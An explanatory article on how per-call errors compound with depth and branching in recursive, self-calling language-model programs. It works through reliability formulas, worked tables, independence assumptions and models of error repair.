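# How errors compound with recursion depth in self-calling language-model programs

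## How a self-calling program works and where it can go wrong

In a self-calling program, a language model can send subquestions to fresh copies of itself and use their answers. Given a thousand contracts to review, the model might send ten contracts each to a hundred copies and write its review from their findings. Any copy with too large a share can divide it again, so the questions form a tree. Developers build such programs mainly because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers tend to get worse as that text gets longer. Splitting the work keeps each piece short, but the final answer then depends on many runs of a fallible model, and errors in those runs may compound as the tree gets deeper.

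A call is one run of the model on one question in its own context. The call at the top of the tree is the root. A call that generates subquestions is a parent, a call that answers one is a child, and a call that generates none is a leaf. Calls in the middle of the tree are both parents and children. The number of subquestions a parent generates is its branching factor. Each child returns a subanswer, and the parent turns these subanswers into its own answer in a step called synthesis.

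### Call and return

Two operations, call and return, are enough to build such a tree. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines them as rules for a stack of texts, of which the model reads only the top one. A run starts with a single text, the root question. The model writes out its reasoning until it produces a subquestion between two reserved markers. The program then pauses this text, the parent, and places a new text, the child, on top of the stack. The child contains only the subquestion. The same model works on the child and may call further children in the same way. When the model writes an answer between a second pair of markers, the program removes the child from the stack, appends only the answer to the parent, and lets the parent continue. The run ends when the root returns an answer.

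*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic example that shows what information passes between calls. The task is to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit at each step. When this runs as nested calls, the root calls a child to compute the square, and that child calls its own child to do the doubling. The innermost call returns 4. Its parent squares this to get 16 and returns 6, and the root adds 1 and returns 7. The root's context never contains the 4. If the innermost call had returned 5 by mistake, its parent would have squared this to get 25, and the root would have received 5 instead of 6, with none of the working. A log of the run can preserve the children's working, but the parents do not read the log.

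Under the basic rule, the parent keeps only what it wrote before the call, so its context shows the answer without the subquestion. Yang, Srebro and Li describe two variants, both of which they used when training a model to solve logic puzzles by recursion. In one, the parent keeps the subquestion next to the answer. In the other, every child receives the root question as a fixed opening to its text. These choices affect which mistakes are possible. A parent with a bare "12" in its context can attach the number to the wrong thing, and a child that never receives the root question cannot tell when its subquestion misses the point.

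Under this definition, a run can also have no result. This happens when a call that the root depends on never stops, or ends in something other than a well-formed call or return. Practical systems set a limit on the number of steps.

### The same thing in code

In recursion of this kind, a call must still read its whole input before dividing it up. If the root question comes with ten million words of documents, the root's context must hold them all. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the recursive language model, or RLM, which avoids this problem by keeping the input out of the model's context. The program stores the input as a variable in a Python environment, where code can search it, cut it up and pass pieces of it on. The model starts with only a short description of the input, which covers its length, how it begins and how to access the rest.

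The system then runs in a loop. The model writes code, the environment executes it, and a shortened version of the printed output goes back into the model's context for the next round. Intermediate results stay in the environment as variables. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, which it can write out or supply by naming a variable that already holds it.

Sub-calls are ordinary functions in this environment, so the model can place them inside loops. Suppose the input is a list of 1,200 quiz questions, and the task is to count those whose answer is a place. The root might write something like this:

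```python
total = 0
for i in range(0, 1200, 100):
    batch = "\n".join(questions[i:i+100])
    reply = llm_query("How many of these questions have a place "
                      "as their answer? Give only a number.\n" + batch)
    total += int(reply)
```

These few lines make twelve calls, each on a hundred questions, and the same code could make twelve thousand on a longer list. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main difference from systems in which a model delegates by writing out each subtask in words, since a model can write out only so many. Code can also do the synthesis. Here Python adds the counts without arithmetic errors. In other cases the root passes the collected subanswers to one more call for a summary, or reads them and writes the answer itself. The synthesis is then as fallible as any other model output.

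A self-calling program sometimes calls a different model instead of a copy of itself. In their experiments with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, Zhang and colleagues used the full model for the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls to save money. The root and its sub-calls can then have different error rates because they use different models, as well as because they do different jobs.

### HCH and the wish for deep trees

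Interest in very deep trees is older than these systems. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised tree in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without limit. It interested alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, because some tasks, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are too complex for one person to perform or even to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a procedure in which a person chooses subquestions, copies of a model answer them, the person combines the subanswers, and the model is trained on the result. Repeated as the model improves, this is meant to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of that person. With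 two assistants to each person, a tree of a hundred levels would contain about 10<sup>30</sup> people, so the training has to stand in for a tree that nobody could run. Ought (2018), a non-profit that studied such trees, also hoped they would be safer, since any bad outcome would have to arise through a series of steps that people had endorsed, though it described this as far from a guarantee. The tree must also find the right splits, which is harder than executing them. Ought pointed out that a tree of small questions can in principle run any algorithm, so if it cannot solve a problem, the obstacle is coming up with a program made of short tasks. For example, someone halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up concepts over many earlier exercises, and it is unclear how a crowd of people with fifteen minutes each would replace those concepts.

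### Counting depth

Papers on recursion disagree about where to start counting, and the same number can mean different programs. The natural scale is the number of levels of calls below the root. Zhang and colleagues follow it. Their depth 0 is a model that writes code but cannot make sub-calls, depth 1 allows sub-calls to a plain model, and from depth 2 upwards a sub-call can itself be an RLM, with its own code environment and its own children. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a reproduction of the RLM work, keeps this convention. Yang, Srebro and Li count the root as well, because they measure the height of the stack. For them depth 1 means no recursion at all. (Their introduction departs from this once and uses "depth 1" loosely for a single level of recursion.)

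| Levels of calls below the root | Depth in Zhang and colleagues | Depth in Yang, Srebro and Li |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0: code, no sub-calls | 1: ordinary generation, no calls |
| One | 1: sub-calls to a plain model | 2: children that ask nothing further |
| Two | 2: sub-calls that can make sub-calls | 3: children that call children |

The lowest levels of the two schemes also differ in what the model can do. An RLM at depth 0 still has its code environment, so it can search or count with code, whereas depth 1 in the other scheme is a plain model writing a single text.

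The depth figures for RLMs are also easy to misread because they are maximums. When the maximum depth is above 1, the model can choose between two functions, one that makes a plain call and one that starts a new RLM on a piece of the input. At the maximum depth, the second function falls back to the first. A run with a maximum depth of 3 may therefore use only one level of calls, or none, if the model makes no deeper calls. Comparing depth 1 with depth 3 thus compares what the root was allowed to do, and the resulting call trees may have been about the same size. This matters because the measured effects of depth differ from model to model.

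### One count and three kinds of error

The quiz questions above are a simplified version of a task that Zhang and colleagues used to test RLMs, taken from OOLONG, a benchmark for reasoning over long inputs. The list in the original task can contain thousands of general-knowledge questions, each belonging to one of six kinds, such as "location", "human being" or "numeric value". The list does not include these labels, and a keyword search is a poor substitute for reading the questions because the labels depend on meaning.

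The same list of 1,200 can be processed with two levels of calls below the root. The root cuts it into three blocks of 400 and gives each to a child. Each child cuts its block into four batches of 100 and gives each batch to a leaf. That makes sixteen calls, counting the root, three children and twelve leaves. If every call works correctly, the counts are as follows.

| Block | Counts from the four leaves | Subanswer to the root |
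|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 to 400 | 18, 22, 19, 21 | 80 |
| Questions 401 to 800 | 25, 17, 20, 23 | 85 |
| Questions 801 to 1,200 | 15, 24, 16, 20 | 75 |

The root adds 80, 85 and 75 and answers 240. Each leaf has in effect labelled a hundred questions but returns only one number. The three numbers the root adds summarise 1,200 judgements.

A bad split can make the final answer wrong even if every child correctly answers the question it receives. Suppose the root's code stops at question 1,000. The third child then receives 200 questions and correctly returns 39, and the root wrongly answers 204. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar run, in which the model Qwen3-Coder had 3,182 questions to go through but wrote code that covered only about the first thousand. Its final answer was still correct. The task was to say which of two kinds was more common, and a partial count can be enough for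 that.

A subquestion can fail because of its wording as well as its coverage. If the root asks a child to count questions "about places", the child may well include "Who founded Rome?", even though the answer is a person. That is a reasonable reading of the instructions, and nothing in the child's context would correct them. Other tasks can't be divided in the obvious way. Each question in the OOLONG list comes with a user number, and the same user can appear many times. The root can't find how many different users asked about a place by adding up the number of users in each block, because anyone who appears in two blocks is counted twice. The children would have to return the user numbers themselves. If they return only totals, the root can't recover the answer, so the mistake lies in the split even though it shows up when the root adds the totals.

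A child call can also return a wrong answer to a good question. Suppose the second leaf in the first block mistakes three questions about people for questions about places and returns 25, where the true count is 22. Its parent adds correctly and returns 83, and the root adds correctly and answers 243. All three calls return wrong numbers, but only the leaf made a mistake. The per-call error rate is the probability that a call errs when everything given to it is correct, so it counts the leaf's mistake but not the wrong totals above it. Whether the leaf's mistake matters depends on the root's task. It makes an exact count wrong, unless another leaf misses three questions, but if the root only had to determine whether the list contains more than 200 such questions, 243 leads to the same answer as 240.

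The parent can still go wrong when the split is sound and the subanswers are right. The root might add 80 and 85, overlook the third block and answer 165. It might also ignore the subanswers and give its own figure. Doing the addition in code prevents the first error but not the second. In another run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the task was to list pairs of users whose questions met certain conditions. Qwen3-Coder built the list from its sub-calls and stored it in a variable. This list was correct as long as the sub-calls had labelled the questions properly. The model then repeated the whole process several times and, instead of returning the stored list, wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

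The same mistake can occur at any parent, and one level up it looks like a wrong subanswer. If the first child drops a batch and returns 61, the root receives a wrong number, and only inspecting the child would reveal that all four leaves were right. The repair depends on the cause. Rerunning a leaf may expose a mislabelled question, but it doesn't help when the list was cut off at question 1,000, because the leaves that ran were already correct and the missing questions are still missing. You can't tell from the answer alone which repair is needed, because 204, 243 and 165 are all believable counts for a list of 1,200.

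## The case that errors multiply through the tree

A bad split, a wrong subanswer or a faulty synthesis can each spoil a parent's answer, so a parent may be less reliable than its children, and the call above it less reliable still. Yang, Srebro and Li argue that depth is the main source of a recursive model's power, but they acknowledge that mistakes in subtasks may spread to the final answer, especially as the recursion gets deeper.

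### From one parent to a whole tree

Three probabilities are enough to express this concern as a formula. Let *a* be the probability that a leaf answers its question correctly. Let *v* be the probability that a parent's split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subquestions would be enough to answer the parent's question. Let *c* be the probability that synthesis succeeds when the split is valid and every subanswer is correct.

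*Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of search systems in which a main model sends queries to a small sub-agent, shows why the split needs its own probability. In one example, the system had to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main model, it searched for Hugh's father, then for the father's mother, and answered correctly. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the main model, it searched for Hugh's mother first. The sub-agent correctly returned Anne Livingstone, and the next query was about her parents. The final answer was wrong even though every lookup was accurate.

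Now suppose that every parent asks *b* subquestions, and count depth as the number of levels of calls below the root. A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf, so its success probability r<sub>0</sub> is *a*. A tree of depth *k* is a root with *b* trees of depth *k* − 1 beneath it. If the split, the synthesis and all *b* subtrees must succeed, and if they fail independently of one another, their probabilities multiply:

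r<sub>k</sub> = v c (r<sub>k−1</sub>)<sup>b</sup>

At depth 1 this gives vc · a<sup>b</sup>. At depth 2 the root has *b* such trees beneath it, so the result is vc · (vc · a<sup>b</sup>)<sup>b</sup>, or (vc)<sup>1+b</sup> a<sup>b²</sup>. Each further level raises everything below it to the power *b* and adds one more factor of vc for the new root. At depth *d*, for any *b* above 1:

r<sub>d</sub> = (vc)<sup>(b<sup>d</sup> − 1)/(b − 1)</sup> · a<sup>b<sup>d</sup></sup>

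Each exponent is a number of calls. The tree has b<sup>d</sup> leaves and 1 + b + b² + … + b<sup>d−1</sup> = (b<sup>d</sup> − 1)/(b − 1) parents, so the formula multiplies one success probability for every call in the tree. The same counting works for trees that branch unevenly. The quiz tree had four parents and twelve leaves, so its success probability is (vc)<sup>4</sup> a<sup>12</sup>.

Carlo Nicolini (2026), in *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems*, describes the same quantities in a more general setting. At each node the model either answers directly or splits the question, and both the choice and the split are partly random. The same question can therefore produce different trees on different runs, and reliability is an average over all possible trees. When a node splits, Nicolini distinguishes three events: the split is valid, each child succeeds, and the composition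 of their answers succeeds. The node's reliability is the chance that it answers directly times the accuracy of direct answers, plus the chance that it splits times the success rate of splitting. If every node above the leaves splits into *b* parts and needs all of them, this reduces to the formula above.

Nicolini's version also makes it easier to judge whether a parent should have split at all. If three children each succeed 99% of the time and vc is also 99%, splitting succeeds about 96% of the time, so it helps only if a direct answer would be right less often than that. In a follow-up, *A missing local law* (2026), Nicolini treats invalid splits, fragile synthesis and the computation required as a "tax" on decomposition, and proposes that a node should split only when the combined promise of its children outweighs the tax.

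The factors in such a product are easy to undercount. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a version of the RLM in which fixed code does the splitting and most of the merging, and derived a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound correctly has one factor for each leaf, but it has only one synthesis factor for each level of the tree. This makes no difference if the merging code is perfect. If a fallible model does the merging, each merge needs its own factor, so a tree of depth 5 with three children per parent needs 121 synthesis factors instead of 5. If each merge is 99% accurate, the product of these factors is 30% instead of 95%.

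Roy and colleagues then rewrite the leaf term as if it also had one factor per level, and conclude that accuracy falls only as a power of the input's length. This doesn't follow from their bound, which has one factor per leaf. The same tree has 243 leaves, and if each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 9% of the time. The number of leaves grows in proportion to the input's length, so the bound falls exponentially with length.

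### What a 1% error rate does

The simplest case is the independence model, in which every call errs independently at the same rate ε and any error spoils the result. A parent's ε covers both the split and the synthesis, so vc and *a* both equal 1 − ε. A tree of N calls then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove the same formula for a task of N steps and note that it never exceeds e<sup>−εN</sup>. The table applies the formula to trees in which every parent has three children.

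| Depth | Calls | Success at 1% error per call | Error per call that allows 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 0.81% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 0.26% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 0.087% |
| 5 | 364 | 2.6% | 0.029% |

A model that errs once in a hundred calls is adequate for the small trees and nearly useless for the largest. To succeed 90% of the time at depth 5, it could err only about once in 3,500 calls. If parents can err separately in the split and the synthesis, each 1% of the time, success at depth 5 falls to 0.8%.

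The success rate falls exponentially with the number of calls. At a constant branching factor, the number of calls grows exponentially with depth, so success falls faster than exponentially with depth. When the branching factor is three, adding a level puts three copies of the old tree under a new root. All three must be right, so the new success rate is roughly the cube of the old one. The decline therefore looks gentle at first and then steepens. A success rate of 67% drops to about 30% with one more level and about 3% with two.

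A better model, with an error rate ten times lower at 0.1%, postpones the collapse by only two levels. The tree then succeeds 69% of the time at depth 5, about a third of the time at depth 6 and 4% of the time at depth 7. For the hundred-level tree of people with two assistants each, a 90% success rate would require fewer than one error in 10<sup>31</sup> calls.

In a chain of nested calls, such as the earlier arithmetic example, each parent has a single child. Each extra level therefore adds one call, and the probability of success falls only exponentially with depth. The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied this form of the argument to the successive words of a single answer.

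In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of decline within single answers. They had GPT-4 and a specially trained GPT-3 write out their working on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, and compared each intermediate result with the correct one. Nearly all the results in the first layers of the calculation were right and rested on correct working, but in later layers that share fell sharply towards zero. Usually, more errors came from correct operations on wrong inputs than from new mistakes on correct inputs. These were 2023 models working in one continuous text, so the percentages are weak evidence about fresh calls to current models, but the pessimistic view describes the same mechanism, in which errors spread from one step to the next.

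### Depth and size

Depth and size grow together in the table above, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from depth itself. Keeping the number of leaves fixed separates the two. Each parent turns *b* answers into one, removing *b* − 1, so combining *n* leaf answers into one final answer takes (n − 1)/(b − 1) parents. That is n − 1 parents in a binary tree and one parent in a flat tree, where the root calls all the leaves directly. The results below are for 64 leaves and a 1% error rate per call.

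| Children per parent | Depth | Parents | Total calls | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 65 | 52% |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 73 | 48% |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 85 | 43% |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 127 | 28% |

Going from depth 1 to depth 6 less than doubles the number of calls. Depth lowers reliability here because it adds parent calls that can err, but the leaves alone already bring success down to 53%. Success falls much more steeply in the earlier table because the number of calls triples with each level.

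This comparison favours the flat tree by assuming that combining 64 subanswers is no harder than combining two. That is about right when code adds them up, but probably not when a model has to read and reconcile 64 reports. Still, all 63 parents in the binary tree succeed together 53% of the time, so the flat tree's only parent would have to fail almost half the time before the binary tree did better. Roy and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the OOLONG task and found that accuracy fell from 48.3% to 43.6% when the model, rather than code, combined the subanswers.

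A program can split the same text into a few large pieces or many small ones, with one leaf for each piece. Whether the gain from shorter pieces outweighs the extra chances of error depends on how quickly accuracy falls with length. Roy and colleagues assume that it falls exponentially from a peak value. Suppose the peak is 99% and the length of the full text multiplies this by 0.8, so that one call reading all of it succeeds 79% of the time. If the text is cut into ten equal pieces, the length factor for each piece is the tenth root of 0.8, or about 0.98, and a leaf succeeds about 97% of the time. But all ten leaves succeed only 72% of the time, because the ten length factors multiply back to 0.8 and the 1% base error applies ten times instead of once.

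Under that assumption, splitting never helps when every piece must be right and the whole text fits in one call. It can help if accuracy drops more steeply at great lengths, and it may be the only option when the text doesn't fit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) divide tasks into the smallest possible steps. They raise the objection that dividing a task into many calls creates many possible points of failure where there was one. They answer, as do Yang, Srebro and Li, that a single call's chance of being right also falls exponentially as the call gets longer. This answer removes the presumption in favour of the single call, but it doesn't raise the tree's chance of being right, which is still the product of the chances for each call.

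### What the product assumes

The numbers so far rest on four assumptions: all calls have the same error rate, their errors are independent, every call is essential, and nothing repairs an error. Assuming equal rates mostly just simplifies the arithmetic. If some calls are harder than others, the product has a different factor for each, and a few error-prone calls can account for most of the failures.

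Whether errors are independent matters far more. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of AI systems that work out value-added tax, warns that their errors rarely are. For example, misclassifying a sale can cause errors in the steps that determine the jurisdiction, the rate and any exemption. The accuracy of the whole system may therefore be higher or lower than the product of the step accuracies. It tends to be higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are spread out or handoffs between steps introduce new ones.

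In the tree of 40 calls, each with a 1% error rate, the overall failure rate depends on how often errors occur in the same run. If all the errors fall on the same 1% of root questions, the tree fails 1% of the time. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, it fails 40% of the time. If errors are independent, it fails 33% of the time, which is close to the maximum.

The upper end of that range is an instance of the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the root returns a wrong answer, either it made a mistake of its own or one of its subanswers was wrong. The same holds for the child that returned the wrong subanswer, and so on down the tree, so every wrong answer at the root traces back to a call that erred although everything it received was correct. If there are N calls and each errs in this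 way with probability at most ε, the tree fails with probability at most Nε, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. Nicolini states the bound for the essential nodes, a set such that the root can fail only if at least one node in it does, so calls outside the set add nothing to the sum.

For small error rates, the union bound gives nearly the same result as assuming independence. It guarantees a 90% success rate at depth 5 if the error rate is below 0.1/364, or 0.027%, compared with 0.029% under independence. For high error rates the bound is useless. At depth 4 with a 1% error rate, it shows only that the chance of failure is at most 121%. So a very low error rate makes a large tree reliable whether or not errors are independent, but predicting that a large tree with ordinary error rates will almost certainly fail requires an assumption close to independence.

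Liu and colleagues show that the product can also be a lower bound on the probability of success. Suppose each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε after every possible correct history. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives at least (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, whether or not the steps are independent. This condition is stricter than an average error rate of ε, because it must hold even when earlier successes lead to unusually hard questions. Liu and colleagues also construct a case with irreversible errors where the probability of success is no higher than this bound, and point out that a system able to repair its errors may not need such a low error rate.

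Dependence between steps can also lower accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested a small model on building segment trees, data structures that summarise ever larger stretches of a list. The work branches and merges much like recursive calls, although the model did it all in one text. The model handled individual operations almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole construction quickly fell to near zero as the lists got longer, even after further training on those operations. Training on whole constructions helped a great deal, though accuracy still dropped sharply on long lists. If each operation had kept a 99% success rate, a few dozen would still have all succeeded more than half the time, so the operations were probably harder inside the larger task, where the model had to find and match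 results from earlier branches. Error rates measured on isolated subquestions may therefore be too low for calls inside a real tree.

The assumption that every call is essential errs in the other direction. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses the same formula to model wrong facts in an agent's context, but concedes that it overestimates failure because one wrong fact in a long context is usually survivable. When Dziri and colleagues had models multiply a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. They suspect that the models had memorised many of the products, so the result may not carry over to less familiar tasks.

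In their mathematical analysis of an operation applied repeatedly, they also assume a small chance that a wrong intermediate result leads back to the right one, so the success rate need not fall to zero. With a 1% chance of error and a 0.1% chance of recovery at each step, it can level off at no more than about 9%. Recovery this rare barely helps, but a parent that often reaches the right answer despite a wrong subanswer would change the calculated success rate at every level.

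### When one success is enough

The product also depends on whether the children are parts that must all succeed or alternatives of which one suffices, a distinction Nicolini draws. Suppose a parent has three children that each succeed 67% of the time. If each child counts a different block of a list, the parent needs all three counts and gets them 30% of the time. If all three attempt the same question and one correct answer is enough, the parent gets one 96% of the time, because it lacks a correct answer only if all three fail. For b children that each succeed with probability r, the probability is r<sup>b</sup> for parts and 1 − (1 − r)<sup>b</sup> for alternatives, so adding children lowers the first and raises the second.

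When the children are alternatives, the parent must still select the correct answer, so Nicolini multiplies the second expression by the probability that it does. If that probability is 99% at every parent and the leaves are also 99% accurate, a tree made entirely of alternatives stays about 99% accurate at any depth. A failed leaf rarely matters, and almost all the remaining risk is that the root selects a wrong answer. But each leaf is another attempt at the original question, so the tree does not shorten a long task.

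Some tasks fall between the two. If a question concerns a single clause in one of a thousand contracts, only the call that reads that contract has to find the clause. Roy and colleagues point out that if the merging is perfect, accuracy on a question that one leaf can answer need not fall as the input grows. The other 999 calls affect the answer only if they return false matches that the parent chooses over the real one.

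A program can also try each part several times, which uses the attempts better than repeating the whole task. Liu and colleagues prove this for two independent subproblems. If each has a 50% chance of success, at least one of two complete attempts solves both 44% of the time. Trying each subproblem twice and keeping a correct answer from either attempt solves both 56% of the time. The difference is much larger for large trees. The tree of depth 5 with a 1% error rate would need 89 complete runs, or more than 32,000 calls, to have a 90% chance of producing one correct answer, and the program would still need a way to identify that answer.

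These gains also depend on independence. Liu and colleagues gave eight reasoning models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and counted a run as successful only if both answers were right. Single runs succeeded 8.2% of the time on average. With 128 runs per pair, or 32 for the smallest model, at least one run succeeded for 33.3% of the pairs. If every run on every pair had an independent 8.2% chance of success, 32 runs would have been enough for 93% of the pairs. Changes in the sampling settings between the two measurements may explain some of the gap, but a simpler explanation is that the models failed repeatedly on the same hard pairs. Such clustering makes a tree whose parts must all succeed more reliable than the product of their success rates suggests. It also makes extra attempts, including those that a program puts to a vote, less useful than they appear.

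## The general argument about long chains of fallible steps

Researchers have studied chains of steps for longer than they have studied trees, mostly in single long answers and in agents, programs where a model works through a task one action at a time. Their results bear on the tree formula's assumptions that the error rate stays constant as the work goes on and that nothing repairs an error.

### LeCun's argument

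A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on those already written. In a debate in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which applied the product formula to this process. He let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If that probability is the same for every token and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

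P(correct) = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

With *e* at 1%, this gives 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign of the models could fix the problem. He also doubted that models would recover from errors, because they learn to continue text that people wrote but answer questions by continuing their own text. After a wrong token, the text so far may look unlike anything in the training data, which makes another error more likely.

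Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task that succeeds with probability *s* has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. They call this the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
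| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

The horizon for even odds of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues see this as grounds for optimism, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score but makes the feasible task ten times longer. A pessimistic conclusion is equally valid, because the horizon is finite at any fixed error rate and short for anyone who needs a 99% chance of success.

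### Slips, decisive tokens and clusters

Replies to LeCun mostly do not dispute his algebra. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them.

The strength of these assumptions depends on what counts as an error. Suppose *e* is the chance that the next token rules out every correct answer, given that one was still possible. The product then holds even if errors are dependent, as long as *e* stays constant. But this definition excludes slips that the model later corrects, so *e* may be far lower than the rate of visible slips. If *e* is instead the chance that the next token is a slip of any kind, the formula gives the share of answers with no slips, and the share of correct answers may be much higher.

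Models do correct mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei, 2025) describes cases in which a model reasoning in writing makes a wrong estimate, then revises it and reaches the right answer. In these cases the chance of being right rises as the text gets longer. Miranda adds that a program can supply the correction from outside. For example, a proof checker can reject an invalid step, and the program can then go back and have the model try again.

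Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that most tokens barely matter. They estimate that 5% to 10% are "key tokens", which settle a fact or a logical step, while grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. They therefore use two error rates, one for the *k* key tokens and a much lower one for the others:

P(correct) = (1 − e<sub>key</sub>)<sup>k</sup> (1 − e<sub>non</sub>)<sup>n − k</sup>

If a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, it is correct 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. How much this helps at greater lengths depends on how the number of key tokens, *k*, grows. If 5% of tokens are key tokens at every length, success still falls exponentially, but at one-twentieth the rate. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that *k* grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, because even a book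 draws on a limited number of critical facts. That may be true of some prose, but the main measurement they cite, in which about 9% of tokens depended on distant context, does not show that this share shrinks as texts get longer.

This reply is weaker for self-calling programs, where errors are counted per call. The per-call error rate already ignores harmless slips in wording, and a subanswer is more like a key token than an ordinary one.

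The case against treating errors as independent is stronger. After a wrong key token, a model tends to continue coherently from its mistake, so one bad decision can produce a long run of wrong tokens. The average error rate per token then overstates the risk of failure, as it does when errors cluster in a tree.

### A model with repair

A small change to the product formula shows how much repair can matter. At each step the work is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes off with probability *q*. If it is off track, it returns with probability *r*. The probability x<sub>n</sub> of being on track after *n* steps then follows

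x<sub>n+1</sub> = (1 − q) x<sub>n</sub> + r (1 − x<sub>n</sub>)

In the long run, departures and returns balance, and x settles at r/(q + r). If q is 1% and r is 20%, the work is on track about 95% of the time, however long the chain is. Without repair (r = 0), the probability of being on track tends to zero. Miranda proposes fitting a two-state model of this kind to real success rates and comparing the fit with LeCun's formula. The table compares the two models' predictions when the work starts on track and q is 1%.

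| Steps | No repair | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 57% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 9% | 50% | 95% |

The success rate levels off well above zero only if repairs are at least about as common as errors. When repairs are very rare, the analysis in *Faith and Fate* implies a 9% ceiling on it.

The last column gives the chance of being on track at the end, which matters if the task is to report a final total. If every entry in a ledger must be right, one uncorrected slip is enough to fail, so the first column still applies. Even with r at 20%, 63% of runs go off track at least once in 100 steps.

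The model also assumes that the program can undo every error. If one error in twenty is permanent, such as a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account, the chance of success no longer levels off but keeps falling as the chain grows. It reaches 50% after about 1,350 steps, compared with 69 without any repair.

Checking each step and retrying rejected attempts can stop errors before later steps use them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the whole task succeeds more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. Allowing more attempts would make a step less likely to run out of them, but it would not make accepted results more accurate, and the next step would still use any wrong result that passed the check.

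### Where repair comes from

The repair rate is hard to estimate in general because it depends on what information the model has. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured it directly in a simple case. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed a ledger one record at a time with its thinking mode turned off. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far and some other fields. Its earlier answers stayed in its context, and it never miscounted in 20 runs of 400 steps each.

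Serval then altered one answer in the context after step 100, raising the count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. It added one correctly each time, but its answers remained wrong. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model's repair rate was therefore near zero without the reminder and near one with it.

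The reminder was exact and came from a program that already knew the answer. Real tasks seldom provide such reminders, and models struggle to produce them by rereading their own work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, highlights the finding that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence.

### Errors that make later errors more likely

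An earlier error can also make later steps more likely to be wrong, an effect called contamination. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

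Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, that means an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. At a constant error rate of 1%, the chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

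The errors therefore became more frequent as the task went on. Wrong totals carrying forward don't fully explain this, because the experimenters counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each separately, but did worse when they had to maintain a total.

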